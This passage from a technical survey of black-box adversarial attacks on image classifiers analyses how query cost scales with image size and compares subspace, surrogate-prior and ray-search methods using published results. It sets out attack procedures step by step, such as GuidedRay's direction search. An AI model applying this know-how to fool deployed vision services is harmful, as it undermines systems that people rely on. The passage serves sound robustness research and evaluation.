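The best size for a subspace therefore depends on the query budget. With few probes, the distance is proportional to √*n*/ρ, so going from 9,408 to 37,632 dimensions helps only if the coverage doubles. If the coverage starts at 0.5, the larger subspace would have to contain the entire gradient. With an unlimited budget, any increase in coverage helps.

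The tests of CGBA described earlier fit this. Going from 37,632 to 84,672 dimensions multiplied its median distance after 1,000 queries by 1.49, which is close to 1.5, the square root of the 2.25-fold increase in dimensions. The added frequencies therefore seem to have contributed almost no useful gradient.

In *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) present qFool, which can also draw its probes from low-frequency waves. To choose the size of the subspace, they tried different sizes on 250 ImageNet training images and three networks. Sizes between 70×70 and 90×90 waves worked best, and they chose 75×75. Presumably, smaller subspaces miss too much of the gradient and larger ones make the estimate noisier.

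With about 10,000 queries, the subspace reduced qFool's median distance by 27% on VGG-19, 37% on ResNet-50 and 15% on Inception-v3. If the boundary is flat and each colour channel has its own 75×75 waves, these reductions correspond to coverages of roughly 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The first two are close to QEBA's 0.5, but Inception-v3's lower value suggests that coverage varies a good deal between networks. Liu and colleagues chose the subspace's size using the networks they went on to attack. Someone attacking an unknown service would have to guess the size or use extra queries to find it.

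GeoDA, a later attack by some of the same researchers, may illustrate the limit on coverage. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* reports tests in which GeoDA searched a low-frequency subspace and HopSkipJump searched all dimensions. On a vision transformer (ViT), GeoDA was ahead after 2,000 queries, with a mean distance of 12.9 compared with HopSkipJump's 19.4, but behind after 10,000, at 6.3 compared with 5.6. On Inception-v4, which takes larger images of 268,203 values, GeoDA was still ahead after 10,000 queries, at 9.7 compared with 11.6. A full search should take longer to catch up on a larger image, but the two attacks also move differently, so the subspace may not be the only cause.

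### SLIA and large images

*Decision-Based Black-Box Attack Specific to Large-Size Images* (Wang and Wang, 2022) presents SLIA, a version of HopSkipJump for inputs on which label-only attacks need tens of thousands of queries. SLIA uses a *wavelet transform*, which splits an image into four parts of half the width and height. One part is a coarse copy of the image, and the other three contain the fine detail needed to rebuild it. SLIA adds its probes only to the coarse copy, which reduces the number of dimensions to a quarter, or 37,632 at 224×224.

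SLIA also changes how untargeted attacks start. It replaces only the coarse copy of the image with noise and keeps the original's fine detail, so the first adversarial image is closer to the original than if the whole image were replaced.

Wang and Wang tested the attack on 100 ImageNet photographs from ten classes. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances.

| Task | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
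|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 28.69 | 9.12 | 5.46 | 3.31 |
| | SLIA | 14.73 | 4.85 | 3.59 | 2.98 |
| VGG16, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 26.35 | 12.22 | 9.78 | 7.97 |
| | SLIA | 13.41 | 5.11 | 3.68 | 2.86 |
| DenseNet-201, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 35.20 | 7.74 | 4.52 | 2.92 |
| | SLIA | 17.64 | 6.83 | 2.84 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | HopSkipJump | 54.85 | 27.54 | 17.04 | 9.34 |
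| | SLIA | 49.10 | 26.21 | 16.16 | 9.06 |

In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, SLIA's advantage shrank from 49% after 1,000 queries to 10% after 20,000, as one would expect if the subspace misses part of the gradient. But on the other two networks, the advantage was larger at 20,000 queries than at 1,000.

Searching a quarter of the dimensions can't explain all of this. On a flat boundary it can at most halve the distance, and only if the coverage is 1. SLIA more than halved the distance on VGG16 at 5,000 queries and above, and reduced it by 73% on DenseNet-201 after 20,000. The better start probably accounts for some of the untargeted gains. Targeted attacks don't have this advantage, because SLIA and HopSkipJump both start them from an image of the target class. On ResNet-50, SLIA's targeted distances were only 3% to 10% lower. But on VGG16, after 20,000 queries, SLIA reduced the targeted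 distance from 18.17 to 10.18, so searching fewer dimensions evidently helps on some networks.

The "large" images in these experiments are ordinary 224×224 ImageNet inputs. Wang and Wang tested no other size, so their results don't show how SLIA's performance changes with image size.

The design itself gives some reason for doubt, because a quarter of the dimensions is still proportional to *d*. At 1024×1024, a quarter is 786,432 dimensions, more than five times as many as in a whole 224×224 image. The number of probes needed for a given cosine would therefore still grow in proportion to *d*, only from a lower starting point. A fixed grid of 56×56 coarse pixels has 9,408 dimensions at any image size, so the number of probes would not grow as long as the coverage stayed the same. The coverage would depend on whether a network for larger images still responds to equally coarse patterns.

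### Borrowing a direction from another network

A surrogate model lets the attacker narrow the search much further, to the single direction of the surrogate's gradient (a subspace with *n* = 1). The coverage is then the cosine α between that direction and the target's gradient. A guess at the target's gradient made before querying the target is called a *prior*.

A prior with a cosine α of 0.1 is as accurate as an average of about 2,400 random probes at 224×224, but only 49 at 32×32. Surrogates therefore become more useful as images grow, provided α doesn't fall.

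Prior-OPT, introduced in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, adds priors to Sign-OPT, the attack that looks for the direction with the shortest ray distance *g*. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Follow the current direction on the surrogate until the surrogate's own class changes. This takes no queries to the target.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's score difference at that point. It is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's ray distance, and it serves as the prior.
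3. Draw random directions, and adjust them so that they are perpendicular to the prior and to each other.
4. Query the target once for each random direction, and combine these directions into one according to the signs, as Sign-OPT does.
5. Measure how fast the target's *g* changes along the prior and along the combined random direction, using binary searches. Weight each of the two by its measured slope and add them.

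The last step keeps the attack from giving a prior too much or too little weight. A simpler version, Prior-Sign-OPT, makes one query for the prior and weights the prior the same as each random direction. With 200 directions, even a perfect prior would give a cosine of only 0.07.

With one surrogate and *q* random directions, Prior-OPT's average squared cosine is approximately

α² + (1 − α²) × 2*q*/(π*d*)

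According to the paper's exact version of this formula, one prior improves on Sign-OPT once α² exceeds about 2/(π*d), or α exceeds 0.002 at 224×224. This threshold ignores the queries used by the binary searches. If the two searches in an iteration take 40 queries in total, the prior has to help at least as much as 40 random probes, so α must be above roughly 0.013 at 224×224 and 0.09 at 32×32. This may be why Prior-OPT was not among the best attacks on CIFAR-10, where Prior-Sign-OPT did better.

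The table shows mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. ConViT is a vision transformer with some features of a convolutional network. The row without surrogates gives the results for Sign-OPT.

| Target | Surrogates | 2,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | none | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| | ResNet-50 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| ViT | none | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
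| | ResNet-50 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| | ConViT | 11.7 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Swin Transformer | none | 53.4 | 20.7 | 9.9 |
| | ResNet-50 | 39.4 | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 18.0 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

A closely related surrogate more than halved the distance on ResNet-101 at all three query budgets. On ViT, a ResNet-50 surrogate helped slightly at 2,000 queries but made the result 14% worse by 10,000. Prior-OPT runs its binary searches in every iteration even when the prior is of little use, which leaves fewer queries for random directions.

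A surrogate can help even when its architecture differs from the target's. Using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the surrogate cut the mean distance after 10,000 queries from 35.7 to 18.2 on CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images paired with text. With five surrogates, the distance fell to 5.7. The test included only images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, which may have favoured the surrogates.

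Priors alone are not enough, because the attack needs random directions to keep improving once the surrogate's gradient stops helping. In targeted attacks on another transformer, GC ViT, a version of Prior-Sign-OPT that used only a ResNet-50's gradient stopped improving at a distance of 51.0, while Sign-OPT reached 13.2 after 20,000 queries.

Surrogates also help less in targeted attacks. The direction that leads to the chosen class on the target model may lead to a different class on the surrogate, and Prior-OPT then uses that class's boundary instead. After 20,000 targeted queries on ViT, Prior-OPT with two surrogates reached 12.7, much worse than Sign-OPT's 8.3. Prior-Sign-OPT, which uses far fewer queries on each prior, reached 7.5.

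### A surrogate for the first few hundred queries

*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) introduces SQBA, which first changes the original image according to the signs of a surrogate model's gradient, then improves the result using more gradients from the surrogate. When these gradients allow only very short steps, SQBA switches to HopSkipJump's estimate, which uses random probes.

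Park and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the perturbation's ℓ2 length was at most a tenth of the original image's. On VGG-16, with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate, SQBA succeeded on 65.5% of ImageNet images within 100 queries and HopSkipJump on 2.2%. Within 1,000 queries, the rates were 80.9% and 40.8%. On EfficientNet-b3, with the same surrogate, SQBA succeeded on 33.8% within 100 queries and 55.2% within 1,000.

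Much of this early lead seems to come from the starting point. In the Prior-OPT experiments on ViT, with ConViT as the surrogate, Prior-OPT's mean distance after 1,000 queries was 26.6 from a random start, compared with 12.9 for SQBA. When Prior-OPT, like SQBA, started from an adversarial image made on the surrogate, its distance fell to 8.7. By 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT's distances from the two starts were nearly the same, at 3.5 and 3.8.

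### When the assumptions fail

Whether a low-frequency attack works depends on what changes the network's scores, but these attacks are often justified by what people see in an image. Wang and Wang, for example, point out that most of an image's recognisable content is in its low frequencies and that high frequencies are often noise. QEBA's coverage of 0.5 is better evidence, but it supports only the weaker claim that the gradient is denser in a well-chosen subspace than elsewhere.

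The claim is also less certain for some networks than for others. In the tests behind DPAttack's frequency-based start, ResNet-50's sensitivity to a brightness wave was almost unrelated to how much that wave varies in photographs. Attacks restricted to low frequencies still do well on ResNet-50, possibly because a subspace only has to contain more than its proportional share of the gradient, even if sensitivity to individual waves follows no clear pattern.

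*Adversarial training*, in which a network learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones, is a harder test because it can change which patterns the network responds to. This could raise or lower a subspace's coverage. The experiments on QEBA, SLIA and qFool didn't test this effect, because they used networks with ordinary training.

The evidence on surrogates is clearer. Park and colleagues used surrogates with standard training to attack two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The table compares success rates within 1,000 queries on these networks and on versions of them with standard training.

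| Target | Training | HopSkipJump | SQBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| | adversarial | 22.1% | 22.5% |
| MobileNet-V2 | ordinary | 85.6% | 95.6% |
| | adversarial | 27.6% | 31.9% |

On ResNet-18, adversarial training reduced SQBA's lead from almost 19 percentage points to less than half a point. HopSkipJump's success rate on the defended network was still rising, from 16.5% at 750 queries to 22.1% at 1,000, so there were more images to fool, and a good prior could have helped fool some of them sooner. The ordinary surrogate's gradients evidently provide little information about a network trained this way.

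An attacker can respond by using adversarially trained surrogates. Prior-OPT did best against defended networks when it combined two such surrogates. In the ImageNet tests, however, both the surrogates and the targets were ResNet-50s, which is about the closest match an attacker could get.

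## Measured cost at different image resolutions

Experiments that vary the image size have given conflicting results. In one, attacks succeeded more often on larger images, and in another they succeeded less often unless they got more queries. One would expect attacks to do worse on larger images, because the accuracy of a direction estimate depends on the number of probes divided by the input dimension *d*. Both results can be right, however, because success depends on how much the attacker may change the image as well as on how well the attack searches.

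### Higher success on larger images

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 attacks, resized ImageNet photographs to widths of 32, 64, 128, 224, 256, 330 and 400 pixels, so the input dimension ran from 3,072 to 480,000. The attacks were untargeted, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03 and up to 10,000 queries per image. Both score-based and label-only attacks failed considerably more often on the small images.

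The experiment recorded whether each attack succeeded within 10,000 queries, not how many queries each success took. An image that takes 200 queries at one size and 9,000 at another counts as a success at both, so the curves don't show whether the number of queries needed grows with *d*. They show only that, up to 400×400, any increase was too small to cancel the advantage of a larger image within the query limit.

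Zheng and colleagues explain the result by comparing a small image to a subspace, which usually doesn't contain the nearest boundary point. But their argument is about two searches against the same classifier, and giving a network smaller images also changes how it classifies them.

The set-up changed only the resizing step before each network, so the networks presumably kept weights trained on images of their usual size. At 32×32 they would have misclassified many photographs before any attack began. The success rate excludes those photographs, and the remaining ones are probably the easiest to recognise. Zheng and colleagues found elsewhere in the benchmark that images far from the decision boundary take the most queries. Some of the apparent robustness of small images may therefore come from this selection.

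### Lower success with a fixed budget

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured both success and queries for an attack that reads the classifier's scores rather than only its labels. The attack uses a surrogate model to decide which pixels to try first. For each pixel, it tests all eight ways of changing the red, green and blue values by +ε or −ε, and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin loss. One pass over the whole image takes 8,192 queries at 32×32 and 401,408 at 224×224.

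The table gives the results for ε = 4/255, or about 0.016.

| Image | Query budget | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 92.6% | 1,863 |
| | 10,000 | 99.6% | 1,993 |
| | 20,000 | 100% | 1,997 |
| 64×64 (ImageNet) | 10,000 | 94.9% | 2,687 |
| | 20,000 | 98.8% | 2,957 |
| | 50,000 | 99.7% | 3,108 |
| | 100,000 | 100% | 3,259 |
| 224×224 (ImageNet) | 20,000 | 60.0% | 13,152 |
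| | 50,000 | 89.2% | 19,598 |
| | 100,000 | 98.1% | 21,816 |
| | 200,000 | 99.6% | 22,617 |
| | 400,000 | 99.9% | 23,003 |

With a large enough budget, the attack succeeded on nearly every image at every size. With 20,000 queries, its success rate fell from 100% to 98.8% and then to 60% as image size increased. The means appear to count each failed image as using the full budget, because the rows are otherwise inconsistent. The last row for each size therefore gives the best comparison. From 64×64 to 224×224, *d* grows by a factor of 12 and the mean number of queries by a factor of 7.

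At eight queries per pixel, these means correspond to about 250 pixels (24% of the image) at 32×32, 410 (10%) at 64×64 and 2,900 (6%) at 224×224. A larger image therefore needs changes to more pixels, but to a smaller share of them.

Knowing which pixels matter also helps more on large images. At 224×224 with 20,000 queries, GreedyPixel's success rate was 54.9% when it visited pixels in random order, 60.0% when it used a surrogate model's ranking, and 86.1% when it used a ranking from the target model's own gradients. At 32×32, the success rate was 100% in all three cases.

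### How a looser bound offsets a poorer direction

A perturbation within an ℓ∞ bound of ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√*d*. For the bound of 0.03 in *BlackboxBench*, this maximum is 1.7 at 32×32, 11.6 at 224×224 and 20.8 at 400×400. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) defend scaling the ℓ2 bound with √*d* because it keeps the perturbation's length in the same proportion to the image's length, which could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception.

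The extra length lets the attacker succeed with a less accurate direction. On a flat boundary, a perturbation in a direction with cosine *c* to the normal must be 1/*c* times as long as the shortest one. If the shortest distance is 1 at every size, the attacker needs a cosine of at least 1/(ε√*d*), so the required squared cosine is proportional to 1/*d*. The number of probes needed to reach a given squared cosine grows in proportion to *d*, so the two effects nearly cancel.

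The table uses the earlier formula for HopSkipJump's average, with an ℓ2 bound of 0.03 × √*d*. In the last column, the shortest distance is instead assumed to start at 1 and grow in proportion to √*d*, which keeps the required cosine at 0.60.

| Image | Longest perturbation allowed | Cosine needed if the shortest distance stays at 1 | Probes in that case | Probes if the shortest distance grows with √*d* |
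|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 2,730 | 2,730 |
| 64×64 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 1,920 | 10,900 |
| 224×224 | 11.6 | 0.086 | 1,760 | 134,000 |
| 400×400 | 20.8 | 0.048 | 1,750 | 427,000 |

If the gradient is spread evenly, an ℓ∞ attack that changes every value by ε, using the signs of the gradient estimate, needs about 1.6 times as many probes on the larger images. The number of probes doesn't depend on *d* as long as the shortest distance stays the same.

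If the shortest distance is 2 instead of 1, no number of queries is enough at 32×32, because the bound allows a distance of only 1.7. At 224×224, about 7,200 probes are enough, which fits within a budget of 10,000. This would produce the pattern in *BlackboxBench* even though every direction estimate is worse on the larger image.

GreedyPixel can't take advantage of the looser bound with so few queries, because it needs eight for every pixel it changes. With 20,000 queries it can change at most 2,500 pixels, or 7,500 values, which gives an ℓ2 length of at most 1.36. At 64×64 that is most of the 1.74 its bound allows. At 224×224 the bound allows 6.1, but 20,000 queries still limit the attack to 1.36. HopSkipJump and Square Attack change values all over the image from the start, so their query budgets don't limit the ℓ2 length in this way.

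### How the shortest distance changes with resolution

The effect of image size on the number of queries thus depends largely on how the shortest distance to the boundary changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that this distance stays roughly constant in ℓ2. Consider a network whose single output is a weighted sum of *d* input values. Designers usually start training with random weights of size about 1/√*d*, so that the output stays in the same range for any *d*. The squares of the weights then add up to about 1, so the ℓ2 length of the gradient stays roughly constant as *d* grows. But the absolute values of the weights add up to about √*d*, so an attacker who shifts every input value by ε in the right direction changes the output by about ε√*d*.

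They proved that the same scaling holds at the start of training for a broad class of networks, including ordinary convolutional ones. The proof doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet-50. To see what happens after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64×64, 128×128 and 256×256 by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. The networks had the same number of parameters and about the same accuracy on unaltered images, but those for larger images were more vulnerable to a gradient attack with a fixed ℓ∞ bound. The sum of the absolute values of the gradient grew in proportion to √*d*, as predicted.

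Adversarial training weakened the √*d* dependence and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. The √*d* rule therefore tends to hold under ordinary training, but it does not hold for every network.

A rival theory is that the cause lies in the images rather than the networks. If the images in each class were spread fairly evenly through the *d*-dimensional cube, nearly all of them would lie close to a decision boundary when *d* is large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected that real images are not spread this evenly, and that their distribution becomes more concentrated as resolution rises.

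Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the assumption by measuring the volume of a box that contains all the images in a class. They wrote this volume as *e*^(−λ*d*), where *d* is the input dimension. For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32×32 and 2.91 at 96×96, so each class filled a rapidly shrinking part of the cube. At λ = 0.80, one well-known theorem guarantees adversarial examples only if the mean squared change per value is above about 0.25, but real attacks typically needed 0.0001 or less. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why such small changes work on these images, although another geometric cause remains possible.

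Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then measured how large a perturbation attacks need. They shrank detailed images to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400, and trained separate classifiers for each size. With three sets of images, four types of network and four kinds of training or defence, they had 192 networks in total. For each network, they used a gradient attack to find the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it classified correctly. This change consistently fell as resolution rose. Targeted attacks needed only slightly larger changes than untargeted ones, and the gap narrowed on larger images.

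A smaller change per value can still add up to a longer perturbation. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed photographs, the mean squared change fell from 0.000242 at 64×64 to 0.000043 at 400×400, while the equivalent ℓ2 distance rose from 1.7 to 4.6. For a classifier built on CLIP, the distance rose from 0.15 to 0.29. (CLIP resizes every image to 224×224 internally, so its own input size never changed.) The length allowed by a fixed ε grows by a factor of 6.25 over the same range, which is more than either distance grew, so the attacker still has more room at the higher resolution.

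These distances fall between the two cases in the table. With the table's ℓ2 bound, the formula gives about 7,100 probes at 64×64 and 38,000 at 400×400 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and about 37 and 145 for the CLIP classifier. The number of probes would grow four- or fivefold while *d* grows 39-fold. This estimate is rough because it assumes a flat boundary and these attacks had full access to the networks.

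Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, varied the image resolution while keeping the network fixed. He resized CIFAR-10 images to a chosen resolution, added a perturbation of the same size and rescaled the result to 224×224 for a standard ResNet-50. He optimized each perturbation to make the network assign as many as possible of 1,024 images to randomly chosen classes. At higher resolutions, a single perturbation worked on more images. Its largest change to any pixel value was smaller, while its ℓ2 length was about the same. This is consistent with a roughly constant ℓ2 distance, although the perturbations at different resolutions did not work on the same number of images.

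Other experiments do not show such a regular pattern. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) trained networks on rescaled versions of five standard image datasets and tested them with gradient-based attacks. On two datasets of simple greyscale images, networks were nearly always most robust at the smallest size. On CIFAR-100, undefended networks were most robust at the original 32×32 and less robust at both 16×16 and 64×64. Pan and Zufelt suggest that shrinking these images removes detail that a network needs to distinguish 100 similar classes. They measured robustness by accuracy under attack, which is bound to be low if the network is already inaccurate on unaltered images.

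On ImageNet, their attacks reduced undefended networks to at most 3.1% accuracy at every image size, so no trend was visible. Lorenz and colleagues had the same problem with ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32 and 64×64, where every gradient attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of images. The perturbation required can differ greatly even when success rates are all near 100%.

### Random search and gradient estimation at one size

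The *BlackboxBench* comparison of search methods gives another reason why image size affects some attacks more than others. In untargeted tests on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03, the label-only attacks that Zheng and colleagues classify as random search generally needed fewer queries than those they classify as gradient estimation. RayS and Sign Flip Attack, which changes signs at random, reduced the perturbation quickly. OPT and Sign-OPT still had large perturbations after many queries, while QEBA and two other descendants of HopSkipJump did better.

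The two labels don't quite match what the attacks do. The random-search group includes the Boundary Attack, whose small independent steps make it very slow in high dimensions, and the other group includes Triangle Attack, which doesn't estimate a gradient. The ℓ∞ bound also suits attacks that push every value to its limit, and some of the attacks were designed for a different distance measure. The result therefore supports sign flipping under an ℓ∞ bound, but not random search in general.

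Among score-based attacks without a surrogate model, Square Attack was the best random search method and SignHunter the best gradient estimator, but several attacks with surrogates beat both. Among label-only attacks, CISA, which uses a surrogate to guide its estimates, had the highest success rates and needed the fewest queries.

The ranking was similar when Zheng and colleagues ran targeted attacks of up to 100,000 queries on defended networks. RayS and Sign Flip Attack succeeded on more than 70% of images, QEBA and its relatives succeeded on around 40%, and OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. RayS did surprisingly well, given that Chen and Gu designed it for untargeted attacks.

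### Why CIFAR-10 and ImageNet don't isolate dimension

Most evidence on how image size affects attack cost comes from comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, which also has 100 times as many classes. More classes can bring a wrong class closer to each image, which helps untargeted attacks, and can also narrow the regions that targeted attacks aim for.

The networks also differ, and this alone can greatly change the number of queries needed. GreedyPixel's success rate with 20,000 queries at 224×224 was 84.7% on VGG-19, 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 37.8% on a vision transformer. The mean number of queries ranged from 6,662 to 16,096, although *d* was the same for all three. Zheng and colleagues found that a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, were harder to fool than ResNet-50 or VGG-19 with most attacks.

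This affects GreedyPixel's own table, because its 32×32 row uses CIFAR-10 and a different network. The other two rows use ImageNet, but Wang and colleagues cropped the photographs instead of shrinking them. A 64×64 crop may show only part of an object, so the classifier's confidence may have been lower before the attack. The sevenfold increase in queries between these rows is better evidence of the effect of dimension than the comparison with CIFAR-10, but it doesn't isolate that effect either.

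Enlarging small images keeps the classes and content the same, but it adds pixels without adding detail. If a 32×32 image is enlarged to 224×224 by turning each pixel into a 7×7 block, and the classifier begins by averaging each block, it makes the same decisions as before. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes a decision stays the same size, while the smallest ℓ2 perturbation becomes seven times as large, in proportion to √*d*.

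HopSkipJump would nevertheless need 49 times as many probes to find an equally good direction, because averaging within each block would cancel most of each random probe. An attack that changed whole blocks would need no more queries than before. Tests on enlarged images can therefore measure how many queries an attack wastes on irrelevant dimensions, but not how hard it is to attack a classifier that uses real fine detail. A network trained on the enlarged images may also learn to respond to differences within blocks, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results suggest.

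### A test that would isolate dimension

A better test would start with photographs that have more detail than the largest size under study and shrink them to each size. It would train several networks of the same design at each size and compare only those with similar accuracy on unaltered images. Similar accuracy may be hard to achieve. Pan and Zufelt couldn't get above 65% accuracy on resized CIFAR-10 images without starting from the weights of the 32×32 network.

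A comparison across resolutions should use the same photographs at every size, and every network should classify them correctly before the attack. Zheng and colleagues found that average results hardly changed between random samples of 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, but that results for individual images varied widely. Comparing each photograph with itself at another size would remove much of that variation.

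A gradient attack would first estimate the shortest distance for each image and network. The label-only attack would then run without a fixed bound, recording its distance after every query. This record would give two query counts. The first is the number of queries needed to reach a fixed change per value, which matters to someone trying to keep a perturbation faint. The second is the number needed to reach a fixed multiple of the shortest distance, which measures only the difficulty of the search.

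The flat-boundary formula predicts that, to get within ten times the shortest distance, HopSkipJump needs about 195 probes at 64×64, 780 at 128×128, 3,100 at 256×256 and 7,600 at 400×400. If the measured probe counts grew much more slowly than this, it would mean that bends in the boundary or nearby regions of other classes help the attack more on large images.

Running the same test with probes from a fixed 32×32 grid would show how much of this growth is avoidable. A third run could follow Fort's design, with one fixed network and perturbations of different resolutions, to separate the effect of searching more dimensions from that of training on larger images. The networks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained would be a good starting point because they cover four sizes of the same images and come with measured distances for comparison.

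## Reported failures on large inputs and what they show

An attack can fail on a large image because the classifier is hard to fool, but also because the search ran out of queries, never found a starting point, or made changes that the system erased before classifying the image. Input dimension plays a large part in some of these failures and almost none in others.

### Too few queries

In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. They explain that most targeted attacks would not have produced a single adversarial example with only 10,000. The targeted tests used ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs, with bounds of 0.03 in ℓ∞ distance and 3 in ℓ2 distance. The target for each image was the class with the median score.

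The flat-boundary formula predicts failures like these. To get within *k* times the shortest distance, an attack that averages probes as HopSkipJump does needs about

π*d*/(2(*k*² − 1))

probes. If the shortest distance is about 0.96, the Carlini–Wagner attack's average for targeted attacks on ImageNet, a bound of 3 corresponds to *k* = 3.1 and requires about 27,000 probes at 224×224. After 10,000 probes the attack would still be 4.8 from the original, and after 100,000 it would be 1.8 away. At 32×32, the same *k* takes only about 550 probes. A targeted attack that fails within 10,000 queries on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that the network is robust.

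Chen and colleagues saw a similar difference in the images HopSkipJump produced. Targeted perturbations became too faint to notice after 1,000 to 2,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 to 20,000 on ImageNet. Untargeted attacks needed about 500 queries on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet for good results. Both increases are much smaller than the 49-fold increase in *d*, partly because the same ℓ2 distance is a fainter change on a larger image.

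In untargeted tests on ResNet-50, Zheng and colleagues found some images on which every attack failed or needed a great many queries. Their plots of the decision boundaries around easy and hard images showed that the hard ones were much further from a boundary. Distance also matters a great deal in the formula. At 224×224, an attack needs about 16,000 probes if the bound is four times the shortest distance, but 79,000 if it is only twice that distance. The plots are only weak evidence that distance makes these images hard, however, because they are two-dimensional slices through a space of 150,528 dimensions.

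Attacks can also fail for reasons other than distance to the decision boundary. NES, a score-based attack, estimates the gradient from random probes, while PGD uses the network's gradients. Zheng and colleagues point out that PGD can succeed on an image where NES fails or needs far more queries. The boundary is equally far from the image for both attacks, so the difference must come from how they search.

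A service that blocks the sender can also cut an attack short, however weak its classifier is.

### No usable start

HopSkipJump begins a targeted attack with an image of the target class, but RayS follows a ray of signs that may never enter that class. The ray is also short, because once every value has moved by 1 and the attack has clipped the result to the valid range, the image contains only 0s and 1s and nothing of the original remains.

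In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such rays reach a randomly chosen target class. For each of 5,000 originals per dataset, they subtracted the original from a second image, which came either from the target class or from some other class. They kept only the signs of the differences and tested 200 points along the resulting ray.

| Images | *d* | Classes | Success with an image from another class | Success with a target-class image |
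|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The number of classes seems to matter much more here than the input dimension. The success rate with target-class images falls by more than two thirds from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size. It hardly changes from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet, although *d* grows 49-fold.

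Within 5,000 queries on ImageNet, RayS found untargeted adversarial examples for 93.4% of images with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03. In targeted attacks on the same network, it found none, even with a bound of 0.2. The input dimension was the same in both tests, so it can't explain why the targeted attack failed.

GuidedRay, the attack that Yuan and colleagues propose, searches for a usable direction first:

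1. Take an image of the target class and alter it at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping and enlarging it, or changing its colours.
2. Subtract the original image and keep only the signs.
3. Make one query along this ray, at the same ℓ2 distance from the original as the altered image.
4. If the classifier returns the target class, locate the boundary by binary search and continue with RayS's sign flipping. Otherwise, discard the direction and start again.

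The random alterations matter because similar directions tend to fail together. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions, all derived from target-class images. Individual directions reached the target class at similar rates in the least and most varied sets (38% and 40%), but 27% of the least varied sets contained no successful direction, compared with 2% of the most varied.

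The next table gives the share of images for which each attack found a starting point within 10,000 queries, and the share for which it succeeded within 5,000 queries. The perturbation bound was 0.03 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.2 on ImageNet, so success rates are comparable only within a dataset.

| Images | Attack | Found a start | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | always | 51.8% |
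| | RayS | 41.6% | 38.9% |
| | GuidedRay, 1 target image | 90.6% | 81.0% |
| | GuidedRay, 10 target images | 98.5% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | HopSkipJump | always | 16.6% |
| | RayS | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| | GuidedRay, 1 target image | 41.2% | 30.4% |
| | GuidedRay, 10 target images | 61.3% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | always | 35.5% |
| | RayS | 0% | 0% |
| | GuidedRay, 1 target image | 42.0% | 40.2% |
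| | GuidedRay, 10 target images | 75.1% | 71.4% |

On ImageNet, GuidedRay succeeded almost as often as it found a starting point, so nearly all its failures happened before the main search began. Using more target images raised its success rate a great deal, to 77.4% with 30 images. HopSkipJump always had a starting point, but it often failed because 5,000 queries were too few to bring the image close enough to the original.

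Finding a starting point can use up much of the query budget. With one target image on ImageNet, GuidedRay averaged 6,264 queries in this stage, counting each failed search as 10,000. The successful searches must have averaged about 1,100.

One of Yuan and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with the others. They report that the single query in step 3 succeeded for 47.2% of unaltered target-class images on ImageNet, but that testing 200 points along such rays succeeded for only 10.1%. One point on a ray can't succeed more often than a thorough search of the whole ray, so the two experiments must have differed. Perhaps only the thorough search clipped values to the valid range.

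### Probes lost to rounding

An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, about 0.0039 apart. HopSkipJump's probes are much smaller than this gap, and they shrink as images grow. The table assumes the current image is at an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the original.

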